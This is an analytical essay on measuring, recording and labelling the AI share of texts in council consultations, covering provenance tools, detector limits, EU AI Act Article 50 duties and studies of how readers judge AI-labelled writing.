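People seem most comfortable with AI systems that advise while humans decide. Lünich and colleagues suggest that people accept such arrangements partly because they assume the humans will correct the AI's errors. That assumption can be wrong without anyone noticing. Residents may trust an AI summary of their comments because officials approved it, while officials expect residents to object if something is missing. The arrangement then looks legitimate to both groups, even though nobody has compared the summary with the comments.

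The experiments on over-reliance give little reason to think that the preferred role prevents it, since people who kept the final decision still agreed with most of a model's wrong answers. People were also reluctant to keep working with the devil's advocate, which suggests that they may dislike a role that makes them more critical. A council that chose the most popular role could therefore check the AI's work less than it would have with a less popular role.

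Real safeguards that help people check an AI system can also make them more willing to accept its use. In *Citizens' acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) studied attitudes to AI systems that process permit applications, using a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions whose features vary at random. According to a summary by Pickering and colleagues, people were more supportive when a system was highly accurate and transparent and offered an accessible way to appeal.

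People in such an experiment can only judge a safeguard by its description, and an appeals process may sound reassuring even if hardly anyone uses it. A council could give residents better evidence by testing its own reviewers. Before the reviewers check an AI summary of residents' comments, someone could remove a request from the summary, see whether the reviewers notice, and then restore it. Residents who read that reviewers caught two of ten such omissions would have good reason to read the comments themselves.

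## How the AI share of a text is measured and shown

The AI share of a text depends on whether one counts words or points. For example, a resident gives an AI system 40 words of notes for a comment to the council on the street plan, and it drafts 200 words. She replaces 60 of them with 60 of her own. The AI system wrote 140 of the 200 words in the finished comment, but three of the comment's four points were in her notes.

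| What one counts | How the sum works | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving words | 140 of the 200 words in the finished comment come from the AI's draft | 70% |
| Words produced | The AI wrote 200 words and she wrote 100, including her notes | 67% |
| Ideas | The AI added one of the four points | 25% |

If she then asks the AI to polish the comment and it changes something in every sentence, a label that counts AI-influenced text would show an AI share of 100%.

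Each measure also involves smaller choices about what to count. Leaving her notes out of the words produced raises the AI share from 67% to 77% (200/260). If 20 of the 140 surviving words were already in her notes, crediting them to her would lower the share of surviving words from 70% to 60%. If she had rejected two other 200-word drafts before accepting this one, the AI would have produced 600 of 700 words, or 86%, but the share of surviving words would still be 70%. Counting ideas takes judgement, since "keep the loading bays, but only before 10 a.m." could be one point or two.

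The right measure depends on why someone wants to know. A council that is consulting residents mainly needs their views, so the 25% is more useful to it than the 70%. A publisher that wants to limit machine-written prose would care more about the wording. Rules do not always specify the measure. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, limits AI-generated text to 5% without explaining how to measure it, according to a review of policies on AI-assisted writing in *The Hallmark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2024).

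Any measure also needs data on the text's provenance, meaning who or what produced each part and how. A council could get this data by asking the writer, running the finished text through a detector, or recording the writing with software as it happens.

### Asking the writer

A writer's own statement of the AI share takes almost no effort and keeps her drafts private, but it depends on her honesty and memory. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people remember what they made with AI. Its 184 participants, from the UK and the US, thought up five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote one sentence about each idea. They had to paste in a chatbot's text for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and they produced the rest alone.

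About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had not written. For each sentence they remembered, they were asked whether the idea and the wording were their own or came with AI support. The table shows how often they were right, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Idea | Sentence | Recalled the idea's source | Recalled the sentence's source |
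|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Participants were worst at remembering the source of AI ideas that they had put into their own words. They were right only 37.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers. Writing the sentence seems to have made the idea feel like theirs. Participants also credited the AI with about a third of their own ideas when it had written the sentence.

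The resident could easily make this second mistake, because most of her comment is in the AI's words. Suppose the AI worded all four points and the rates in the experiment apply to her. If she fills in a form a week later, she will on average credit the AI with 1.08 of her own three ideas (3 × 0.36) and 0.79 of its one idea. She would then report an AI share by ideas of about 47%, nearly twice the true figure of 25%. A writer who rephrases the AI's suggestions would tend to understate the AI share.

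Asking people how sure they are would not help much. Participants overestimated their overall accuracy by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. When the idea and the sentence came from different sources, participants' confidence did not help distinguish right answers about the idea from wrong ones.

The experiment was a hard test of memory in some ways. Participants produced 40 short items in one session without knowing that they would have to recall the sources, and later saw only the sentences, without the ideas behind them. Someone who writes a single comment and knows she must declare her use of AI can keep notes. A council should therefore announce in advance that it will ask about AI use, and ask on the submission form, when contributors are more likely to remember. Timely questions are harder to arrange for a strategic plan that several officials draft over months, because much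 of the AI use may have happened long before anyone asks about it.

### Detecting AI text afterwards

Some detection methods compare the finished text with an AI's output. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) explores such similarity measures as a way to gauge AI influence on writing. Hoque and colleagues tried one called BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences two texts share, to find passages that a writer had reworded from an AI's answer. They also tried an OpenAI classifier that estimates whether a text is AI-written. They dropped both methods because their expert advisers found the results inconsistent and not reliable enough.

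Word matching can miss the AI's contribution when a person rewords it. If the AI writes "The council should retain the loading bays" and the resident changes this to "Shops still need somewhere to unload", the two sentences have no words in common, although the idea is the same. Word matching can also overstate the AI's share by counting stock phrases as copied, since two people who have never seen each other's work may both write "at the end of the day". The comparison requires a copy of the AI's answer, which a council that receives only the finished comment will not have.

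A classifier needs only the finished text, but it can flag comments that people wrote entirely themselves. Suppose 40 of the 400 comments on the street plan are AI-written, and the classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 36 AI-written comments and 18 human ones, so a third of the flags are wrong, and the council cannot tell which. Even a correct flag would not show whose ideas the comment contains.

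Writers can also evade detectors. Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues (2026), in *DraftMarks*, interviewed a teacher who found detectors unhelpful because students use "humanizer" programs to get around them. Officials can't rely on their own judgment either. Zindulka and colleagues cite research in which people identified AI text with close to chance accuracy, particularly if they did not use AI regularly.

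### Recording the writing as it happens

Software that records the writing can store what the writer types and pastes, what she asks the AI, and what the AI answers, so the AI share does not have to be estimated from memory or style. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes a commercial example, Grammarly Authorship, which distinguishes typed, pasted and AI-assisted text in the applications it supports and can replay the writing.

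A log records how words entered a document, which is only indirect evidence of who composed them, so it becomes unreliable when text comes from outside. DraftMarks, the system that Siddiqui and colleagues built, counts text as human if it can match the words to keystrokes and as AI-generated otherwise, including text pasted from another application. If the resident pastes in two sentences from an email she wrote to a neighbour, DraftMarks counts them as AI-generated. A chatbot's answer that she reads on her phone and types into the editor counts as human.

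MLA's *What is process tracking and how is it used to deter AI* (2024), a guide for teachers connected with the Modern Language Association, raises the same problem of retyping and warns that programs that simulate human writing may become widely available. It also raises the question of whether tracking amounts to surveillance, and notes that some students want or need to write in a phone or dictation app that the tracking system may not cover. Similarly, a council that accepted only logged comments would make it harder for some disabled residents to take part, possibly including the wheelchair users who asked for the dropped kerb.

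Logging is more practical for the council's own drafts, because the council can choose the software its officials use. Three research systems show how much a log can record.

### HaLLMark

Hoque and colleagues built HaLLMark to help writers keep track of what they take from an AI. The screen has three columns: a text editor, a panel for sending requests to GPT-4, and a summary of how the writer has used it. Text that the writer pastes from GPT-4 turns orange to mark it as AI-written. If she rewrites part of an orange passage, that part loses its colour and counts as human-written. She can also mark any text green as AI-influenced, for example when she has reworded the AI's answer but kept its idea. A pie chart shows the percentages of human-written, AI-written and AI-influenced text.

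A timeline of the writing appears below the chart. A grey block marks each new line the writer starts, and a coloured block marks each request she sends to the AI, with different colours for requests for new text and requests for edits. Pointing at a coloured block shows the request and highlights the text that came from it. Someone who wrote a whole comment and then had the AI correct the grammar would leave a different pattern from someone who started by asking for a draft.

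The distinction between new text and editing matters because most of the policies that Hoque and colleagues reviewed do not require writers to report help with grammar and spelling. HaLLMark uses a language model to sort the requests, and its labels matched the researchers' labels on 96% of 150 test requests.

Thirteen creative writers tested HaLLMark. Each spent 20 minutes writing a story with it and 20 minutes writing another with a plain editor and a chat panel. On average, AI-written text made up 3.48% of the stories written with HaLLMark and 13.66% of the others. But the writers sent about as many requests in both cases, with an average of 6.29 for new text and 2.86 for edits with HaLLMark, compared with 5.66 and 2.65 without it.

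HaLLMark therefore seems to have changed how much of the AI's wording the writers kept, without making them consult the AI less. One writer reported that watching the percentage "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine". AI text counts as human text once the writer rewrites it, so rewriting lowers the measured AI share. This may have improved the stories in some cases and only changed the percentage in others. The writers marked a further 2.99% of their text as AI-influenced, which brings the total to about 6.5%, but this figure depends on their own judgement. If a council published a percentage next to each resident's name, residents would have a similar reason to paraphrase AI text.

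The writers found HaLLMark more useful than the plain editor for communicating their use of AI (6.31 versus 3.14 out of 7). Two had reservations about showing the record to others. One worried that readers would nitpick, and the other did not want to share the summary statistics because people might reduce the work to a single number. Hoque and colleagues suggest that publishers and readers could also use the record, but they tested HaLLMark only with writers.

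### DraftMarks

DraftMarks is for readers. It puts the history of a text on the page itself, using marks that resemble the traces of work on paper:

- **Masking tape** covers new text from the AI. The tape is crumpled where the writer deleted words, torn where she inserted some, and stacked where she asked for several versions.
- **Smudges** cover existing text that the AI reworded, for instance to change its tone.
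- **Eraser crumbs** stand for the writer's requests. Clicking on a crumb opens the request, and a darker crumb means a more complex one.
- **Glue residue** shows where the writer removed AI text. Clicking on it brings the text back.
- **Stencil marks** show where the AI gave feedback, with solid marks if the writer used it and hollow ones if she did not.

The glue marks can show AI influence that a count of surviving words would miss. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of an invented pupil, Lavender, whose essay contains few AI sentences. A glue mark at the end of her first paragraph opens an outline that the AI wrote and she deleted. Her essay still follows the structure of that outline.

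Siddiqui and colleagues first showed a basic version of DraftMarks to seven teachers, seven academic reviewers and seven general readers. The teachers wanted a detailed record because it could show them where a student was struggling, though they noted that they would need time and small classes to read it. The reviewers had little time and mostly wanted to judge the finished text, and one called the marks "extra work". General readers used the marks to decide how far to trust an article and whether to read it at all. DraftMarks therefore shows each group a different selection of marks.

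The researchers then tested the system on 70 people who work with text, such as teachers, journalists and copywriters. Each read a 600-word essay that someone had written with ChatGPT. Half saw it with DraftMarks, and half saw the AI sentences highlighted beside a log of the chat. They all answered seven questions about the essay and how the writer and the AI had worked together. The DraftMarks group got 4.29 right on average and the other group 2.86. The largest difference was on a question about where changes were made, which 51.4% answered correctly with DraftMarks and 2.9% with highlights and a log.

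People in the second group nevertheless felt nearly as well informed. When asked whether they had enough information about the writing process, they gave a rating of 5.24 out of 7, compared with 5.74 in the DraftMarks group. Highlighting can apparently make readers think they understand more than they do, which is a problem for any label meant to reduce over-trust.

The DraftMarks experiment is better evidence about readers than the HaLLMark study, because it tested what readers had understood, whereas Hoque and colleagues asked writers how useful they found HaLLMark for communicating their use of AI. But some questions were about things DraftMarks has a special mark for, such as how the writer used the AI's feedback, and the other group had to search for these in the log. The experiment also did not test whether readers were better at spotting a false or missing claim. Only the DraftMarks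 group rated how much mental effort the task took, so the results do not show how much extra effort their better understanding took.

### Inline annotations

Xiao's system, Reactant, records which request led to which change. A writer types an instruction into the document beside the passage it concerns, like a comment for a co-author. An AI agent, a program that can read and change files by itself, carries out the instructions one at a time. For each instruction, Reactant stores the exact wording, the text before and after the change, and the agent's list of the words it added, deleted or transformed.

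The list is necessary because different edits can turn one version of a text into the same new version. If "recieved" becomes "received", the agent may have corrected the word, or it may have deleted it and written a new one. With the list, Reactant can link the new spelling to the old word and follow it through later revisions. The software checks that the listed changes turn the first version into the second exactly. It cannot check whether the agent described the links between old and new words properly, or whether the new text is correct.

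A reader can click on a word to see the instruction that introduced it, or select a passage and follow it back through earlier versions. In the street plan, this could help an official find out why a sentence is missing. If an early draft had a sentence about the dropped kerb and an instruction to "shorten this section" led to its removal, the record would contain both. But if the AI left the kerb out of its first draft, there would be no earlier sentence to find.

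Xiao used Reactant to write the paper about it. The introduction's 62 recorded versions consist of the original text, 38 versions from instructions and 23 from changes made outside the system. Reactant labels these outside changes "unbound" because it cannot detect whether someone typed the new words, pasted them or used another AI. This is more cautious than the rule in DraftMarks, which would assign the words to a human or an AI, but it leaves the source of more than a third of the versions unknown.

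Three of Xiao's colleagues, all experienced academic writers, used Reactant for four months and gave it at least 100 instructions each. One of them was puzzled by a passage in a paper written with a student, and learned from the record that the student had given the AI a vague instruction, which had also led it to change a second file. Xiao did not compare Reactant with other tools or test it with readers outside the writing team.

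The three systems would mark the resident's comment differently after the final polish. If she pasted the polished version into HaLLMark, all 200 words would turn orange, including her own words that the AI hadn't changed, unless she corrected the colours by hand. DraftMarks would add smudges to show that the AI had reworded existing text. Reactant would leave the unchanged words linked to their earlier origins and attribute only the new wording to the polish. Percentages from different systems are therefore not comparable, even for the same text.

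### Statements by type of contribution

A label could also give short answers to separate questions instead of a single percentage. For the resident's comment, it might read: "Ideas: three mine, one from AI. Wording: AI draft, 30% replaced by me. Editing: AI. Facts: checked by me." This takes a few seconds to read and does not count ideas and commas in the same total.

Existing rules make some of these distinctions. According to Hoque and colleagues, the Association for Computational Linguistics, a society for research on language technology, requires authors to acknowledge new ideas from an AI even if they use none of its text. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, asks for the prompts that authors used to generate large amounts of text. Xiao cites newer frameworks that call for an account of where AI intervened and how people reviewed its output. On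 a label for a council's summary of comments, the description of the review may be the most useful part, provided it specifies what the reviewers did. "Checked by an official" could mean that someone compared the summary with all 400 comments or only read it once for spelling.

Some of the academic reviewers interviewed for DraftMarks wanted a similar distinction. One did not mind AI "in the writing" but cared about it "in the idea phase". Another wanted to know whether the AI had produced new ideas or only polished the text, particularly for authors whose first language is not English. These remarks come from a group of seven, and neither Siddiqui and colleagues nor Hoque and colleagues tested such a statement on writers or readers.

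The main weakness of these statements is that the writer has to supply much of the information from memory. Zindulka and colleagues found that people remember the source of ideas less well than the source of sentences, so the line about ideas is probably the least accurate. If a log includes the writer's notes, she can compare them with the AI's answer, but this won't help with an idea that she took from a chatbot a month earlier and now believes is her own.

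### Choosing between a number, a category, highlights and a history

The formats differ in what they tell readers and in what they demand from readers and writers.

| Format | What it reveals | What it hides | Reader's attention | Writer's privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single percentage | The rough scale of AI use, by one measure | Which parts came from the AI and what kind of help it gave | A few seconds | Exposes little |
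| Category, such as "AI-edited" | The main kind of help | The amount, and any other kinds of help | A few seconds, if the categories are familiar | Exposes little |
| Highlighted passages | Where the AI's wording survives | Borrowed ideas, reworded passages and discarded drafts | Some, throughout the text | Exposes which sentences the writer did not write |
| Full history | Requests, drafts and the order of changes | Anything that happened outside the recording software | A great deal | Exposes notes, false starts and private details in requests |

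A percentage is the easiest format to misread, because it looks exact and readers can't see how it was calculated. Stating what was counted ("70% of the words come from an AI draft") would help and would add only a few words. A category avoids false precision, but mixed work is hard to categorize. The resident's comment could count as "AI-written" because most of the words are the AI's, or as "AI-assisted" because most of the ideas are hers.

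Highlights show a reader which sentences to check, unlike a percentage or a category. But she may be too reassured by a passage without them. In HaLLMark, a paragraph can have no orange because the writer thought of it herself or because she reworded everything the AI gave her. A reader can distinguish these cases by checking the history, if she has time. Spending one minute on the history of each of the 400 comments would take nearly seven hours.

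A full history also exposes things the writer never meant to publish. Suppose the resident tells the AI that her husband has used a wheelchair since his stroke, asks it to make her point about the kerb, and then leaves him out of the finished comment. Anyone who read the history would still see what she had decided to keep private. General readers and reviewers in the DraftMarks interviews wanted writers to control what the software captures, and DraftMarks tracks writing only with permission. Siddiqui and colleagues leave open whether writers should also be able to remove parts of the record. Allowing this would protect the husband's privacy, but it would also let a writer delete the request that produced the whole text.

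It therefore seems reasonable to ask less of residents than of the council. A resident's comment needs at most a short statement of the type of contribution the AI made, since she speaks only for herself and officials have hundreds of comments to read. The council's plan is one document that affects everyone on the street, and officials' instructions to the AI are part of their public work. The council could print a short statement at the top, highlight the AI's wording on request and keep the full history for anyone who wants to know how a sentence got in. It would have to remove residents' personal details from that history, and someone other than the plan's author should decide what to remove.

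## What a label of AI share can and cannot tell a reader

A council that prints a short statement about AI at the top of its street plan can use it to give the AI share of the text, the text's origin, the AI system's role in the decision, or the name of someone who checked the text and is responsible for it.

| Information | Example for the street plan | What residents still don't know |
|---|---|---|
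| Origin | "Contains text from an AI system." | How much of the text, and who chose the content |
| Share | "70% of the words come from an AI draft." | Which words, and whether they are right |
| Role in the decision | "An AI system sorted the comments and drafted the only plan. Residents vote on it." | Whether the plan reflects the comments |
| Checking and responsibility | "A transport officer compared the summary with all 400 comments. Please send her any corrections." | How much of the text she wrote herself |

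None of these can replace the others. If officials asked an AI system which way the traffic should run and based the whole plan on its one-sentence answer, a word count would put the AI share near zero. If they made every choice themselves and had the system write up the result, the same count would give 100%.

Showing the AI share is meant to help residents trust a text by the right amount. Someone who reads that an AI system wrote most of the plan can check it more closely than she would check an engineer's. The label improves her judgement only if she notices it and understands what it measures. The AI share also has to predict errors, or she will check the wrong texts. And she has to adjust her trust by the right amount, because a reader who overreacts will reject good proposals.

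The council can make a label easy to notice by printing it in large type above the plan. Making it easy to understand is harder, because the same comment can have an AI share of 25% or 70% depending on what is counted. Even a plain origin label needs care. CADE Project's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that people in user tests recognised the EU's basic icon, designed around the letters "AI", better with a word such as "modified" beside it.

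### Whether the AI share predicts errors

Suppose a city receives 1,000 proposals in a year, 400 drafted by an AI system and 600 by people. Serious errors appear in 48 of the AI system's proposals (12%) and 48 of the people's (8%). Without a label, a resident should put the chance of a serious error in any proposal at 9.6%, since 96 of the 1,000 have one. If she learns from an accurate label that the AI system drafted it, she should raise her estimate to 12%. The AI system makes serious errors more often than people do, but the label changes her estimate by only 2.4 percentage points.

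Now suppose officials checked half of the proposals. Of the same 96 errors, 15 are in the 500 checked proposals (3%) and 81 in the 500 unchecked ones (16.2%). She would therefore learn much more from a "checked" label than from an "AI" label. If she has time to examine 100 proposals closely, she will find 9.6 errors on average if she chooses at random, 12 if she chooses AI drafts, and 16.2 if she chooses unchecked proposals.

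If instead 21% of the AI drafts and 2% of the human ones contained an error, the total would still be 96, but the AI label would separate good proposals from bad ones better than the "checked" label does. The actual error rates depend on the system, the task and the people it competes with. They can also change when the council installs a new model, even though the label's wording stays the same.

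A percentage is more useful than a plain "AI" label only if errors become more common as the AI share rises, which may not happen. Suppose the resident's 200-word comment contains a wrong street name. Correcting it by changing two words lowers the AI share by one percentage point, while rewriting three sentences for style may lower it by 30 points and leave the wrong name in place. The council's two-page summary has an AI share of 100% whether or not it mentions the dropped kerb.

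Officials can attach a "checked" label without doing much checking. Suppose they glance at 250 of the unchecked proposals, correct nothing and call them checked. If these contain errors at the usual rate of 16.2%, the checked group grows to 750 proposals with about 55 errors. Its error rate rises from 3% to 7.4%, and residents cannot see the change. The original 3% may also have been low because officials chose the easiest proposals to check.

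Readers may still respond badly to an informative label. A resident who rejected every AI draft would avoid 48 flawed proposals but lose 352 sound ones. The label might also not change her judgment at all. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) describes an experiment in which labels changed who people thought had written a text but not how accurate they judged it.

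### Reasons for labelling besides accuracy

A supporter of labels could accept all of this and reply that residents have other reasons to want them. A consultation comment is supposed to show the council what a resident wants. If the priorities in it came from a chatbot, it is misleading as evidence of her opinion, even if every fact is right. A fact-checker would not catch this, but a label that covers ideas could show it.

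Residents also need someone who can explain a plan and correct it, so a name and a telephone number do more for accountability than a percentage. It still helps to know whether AI wrote the text, because an official may be unable to explain a sentence she did not write, and residents can then ask what she told the AI system to do.

A council may also want to detect mass-produced submissions. If 120 of the 400 comments oppose the cycle lane in similar terms, they could come from 120 residents or from one campaigner with a language model. An AI label would not show which. The residents may each have used a chatbot to write up their own view, perhaps because English is not their first language, and a determined campaigner would leave the label off. The council would learn more by confirming that a different person submitted each comment, for instance by posting a single-use code to every address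 on the street.

### What EU law requires in December 2026

EU lawmakers had to choose among these aims when they wrote Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The article distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or market them under their own name, from deployers, who use them professionally. A council that drafts a plan with a language model is a deployer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe four duties, all of which now apply.

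| Who has the duty | What they must do | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of chatbots and other interactive systems | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data | Inform the people concerned | 2 August 2026 |
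| Deployers who publish deepfakes or text on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | 2 August 2026 |

Each duty has exceptions, for example when it is obvious that a person is talking to a machine. An amendment in July 2026 gave older systems extra time, and William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms that this extra time has run out. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or, for most companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

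The guidelines do not bind anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 but left formal adoption until all the translations were ready. Even so, the guidelines are the most detailed account of how the Commission interprets the law.

If the street were in the EU, the duty on published text would probably cover the council's plan. The European Commission counts local democracy and public services as matters of public interest, and one of its examples is an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. A plan on the council's website is clearly published, but a copy sent only to a dozen neighbours might not be, because the Commission excludes small, closed groups.

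The resident has no such duty. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so she could submit a comment written entirely by a chatbot without a label. This protects her from having to account for how she writes, but the Act therefore does little to help the council learn whose views the comments contain.

AI providers must mark their output, which gives the council some indirect help. A provider can mark text with a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its Claude models. But the EU's code of practice on labelling treats texts of fewer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, as often too short to watermark with even basic reliability, and many comments on a street plan are shorter than that. Providers also need not mark standard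 editing, and a European Commission press release gives spelling and grammar correction as an example. The council therefore cannot infer from a missing mark that a person wrote a comment alone, or tell from a mark whose ideas the comment contains.

The Act comes closer to addressing whose views a text carries when it deals with AI agents that act for people. The European Commission states in its guidelines that an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If residents sent agents to question officials about the street plan, the officials would know which resident each agent spoke for, but not whether that resident had approved its arguments.

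The Commission also gives different reasons for different duties. It says that people should know when they are talking to a chatbot so that they can avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust. The invented proposals tested this argument for labels. For published text, the experts who wrote the code of practice say only that the label informs people about artificial origin, and that it does not aim to tell them whether the content is trustworthy. This narrower claim fits the error rates better, since 12% instead of 9.6% is a weak reason to distrust a text.

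### The exception for reviewed text

A publisher can leave the label off a text if someone has reviewed it and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission expects people with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Correcting the grammar or approving the text without scrutiny is not enough.

The exception also lapses if an AI system makes a substantive change after the review. If an official approves the street plan and then asks the system to shorten it, and the system drops the sentence about the kerb, the council would have to review the plan again or label it. The council should also publish contact details for whoever is responsible. Few residents will look for these in a website's terms and conditions, but the Commission accepts them there.

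EU lawmakers therefore treated review as a substitute for disclosing AI use. To see what this does for readers, suppose the 1,000 proposals divide as follows.

| | Checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts | 8 errors in 200 (4%) | 40 errors in 200 (20%) |
| Human drafts | 7 errors in 300 (2.3%) | 41 errors in 300 (13.7%) |

If "checked" meets the EU standard and someone takes editorial responsibility for each checked draft, only the 200 unchecked AI drafts need a label. Of these, 20% contain an error, compared with 7% of the rest. A resident with time to examine 100 proposals would find 20 errors by choosing labelled ones, more than with an "AI" label or an "unchecked" label alone. Exempting checked drafts makes the label more informative, because they are the AI drafts least likely to be wrong. It also gives the council a reason to check its drafts and keeps the label from appearing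 on nearly everything once most officials write with AI.

The drawback is that an unlabelled text might be an AI draft that an expert has checked or a human draft that nobody has checked. In the example, 41 of the 96 errors are in unchecked human drafts, which carry no label. A label for every unchecked text would cover 81 errors, while the EU label covers 40. If residents mainly want to avoid mistakes, a label based on whether someone checked the text would serve them better than one based on who wrote the draft.

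The exception also works less well for summaries than for articles. An official could confirm every sentence in the council's summary without opening the 400 comments or noticing that the summary left out the kerb. If the official had also examined the summary's substance in other respects, the council could claim the exception. Residents would then not learn that an AI system had written the summary or that nobody had compared it with the comments.

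They would be unlikely to find this out later. The code of practice asks organisations outside the media to name the person responsible and describe how they organise reviews, but they need not document the review of each text. A resident who doubts the summary would know whom to ask, but there may be no record of its review.

Editorial responsibility suits a newspaper because its readers can buy another one if it makes too many mistakes. Residents have only one council, and the AI system's draft may be the only plan being considered. They have an interest in knowing this even if every fact in the plan is right. The council can still tell them under the exception, and adding a sentence about the system's role would take almost no effort.

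### Generated and assisted text in the code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives practical guidance on Article 50 of the AI Act. Six independent experts led the drafting, and the final version appeared on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary and adds no duties to those in the Act. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance, and about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) points out that those that don't sign have to show that their own methods meet the requirements.

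According to an article on the legal website Mondaq, an earlier draft of the code would have required deployers to label content as either "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted or AI-manipulated". Human text that AI had rewritten or summarised would have fallen into the second category. Under the final code, signatories must display the letters "AI" clearly, for instance above the text or near its headline. The code encourages them to add whether AI generated or modified the content, but does not require it.

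The EU offers free icons for fully AI-generated content and for partly modified content, plus a basic icon for any AI involvement. According to PayTechLaw, the "generated" icon is only for texts with no human-created elements or editorial control apart from the prompt, and the "modified" icon is only for existing human-made content.

The street plan fits neither description well. An AI system wrote nearly all of it, but the residents' line about loading bays is a human-created element, and there was no earlier human plan for the system to modify. The resident would have the same difficulty if she had to label her comment. Both texts would need the basic icon, possibly with a few words of explanation. People commonly write with AI this way, so a reader will often learn only that AI was involved somehow.

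None of the icons shows an AI share, so they avoid the false precision of a percentage. But "modified" covers both a light edit and a rewrite that changes the argument. The code includes plans for a task force to look for common ways to describe the type of AI involvement.

### How often labels appear

Readers also have to see a label for it to inform them. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, audited AI labels on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They studied images and video, so their results apply only indirectly to text. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

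The researchers collected 10,722 posts at the end of August 2026 by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "deepfake". Three of them then judged by eye which posts in a random sample of 500 met the Commission's definition of a deepfake. The platform had put an AI label on only 33% of the deepfakes they identified in contexts that EU law treats as risky, such as elections and public security. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

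This figure is very uncertain, because experts can't always recognise a deepfake and the sample included only 125 posts per platform. It also does not measure how many people broke the law. Article 50 exempts private users, does not require labels on content from before August 2026, and does not treat a platform as a deployer merely because it spreads other people's posts. The Digital Services Act, a separate law, lists labels as one way for large platforms to reduce serious risks but does not require them.

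A second test avoided the problem of recognising AI content. On 21 September, Rijsbosch and colleagues made images and videos with ten AI tools, uploaded them to the four platforms and waited 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads:

| Platform | Uploads with an AI label |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |

Free tools could detect a signal in 15 of the 17 original files, so the platforms missed many files that carried a detectable signal. All four platforms labelled the files from Google's Gemini, but TikTok and YouTube missed those from OpenAI. When the researchers downloaded their posts again, most of the original signals were gone, apart from those that OpenAI's and Google's own tools could read. Someone who copies a video from one platform to another may therefore remove the evidence of its origin without meaning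 to.

Instagram and YouTube place some of their labels only in a post's description, one or two clicks away, so a viewer who scrolls past would think the post is unlabelled. The Commission does not accept Article 50 labels that people can easily miss in normal use.

With coverage this low, a missing label is weak evidence that a human wrote the text. Suppose that labels appeared on only a third of the 400 AI drafts among the 1,000 proposals, and on no human drafts. The 867 unlabeled proposals would then include about 267 AI drafts. A resident who saw no label should lower her estimate of the chance that an AI system wrote the proposal only from 40% to 31%, though she might easily assume that a human wrote it.

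A council controls its own documents, so it can label them better than a platform that has to guess the AI share. It could put a statement on every plan and summary, including those that people write without AI. A statement such as "No AI used. Nobody has checked the traffic figures" would be more useful to residents than no statement.

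## How readers judge texts and authors labelled as AI-assisted

A resident who learns that an AI system wrote 70% of her neighbour's comment on the street plan may think less of the comment, the neighbour, or both. In most experiments on such disclosures, people give lower ratings once they know about the AI. How much lower depends on what the text is for, how much the AI did, and whether the writer or somebody else revealed its use. Writers who disclose their use of AI can therefore lose trust, which tempts others to understate theirs.

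### Eleven levels of AI involvement

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, tested whether a larger AI share costs a writer more. Their 261 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, each read four texts of about 20 sentences. The texts covered six kinds of communication:

- **Persuading**, such as a campaign speech or an apology letter
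- **Interacting with others**, such as a letter to a friend in hospital
- **Reflecting**, such as a diary entry
- **Describing**, such as an encyclopedia entry
- **Exploring**, such as a report on the effects of a new policy
- **Imagining**, such as a passage from a novel

Participants first rated the invented author of each text. They then read that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, saw those sentences highlighted, and answered the same questions again. The percentage ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The researchers analysed 990 pairs of ratings, five for each combination of text and percentage (18 × 11 × 5).

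Participants rated how trustworthy, caring, competent and likable the author seemed, and whether they would want further contact. All five ratings fell, and fell further as the AI share rose. The table shows the changes at an AI share of 50% for two kinds of text, on a scale from −3 to +3. The figures are calculated from the researchers' regression results, assuming the researchers entered the AI share in standard deviations, as the size of their standard errors implies.

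| Rating of the author | Describing | Interacting with others |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Caring | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Competent | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Likable | −0.6 | −1.1 |

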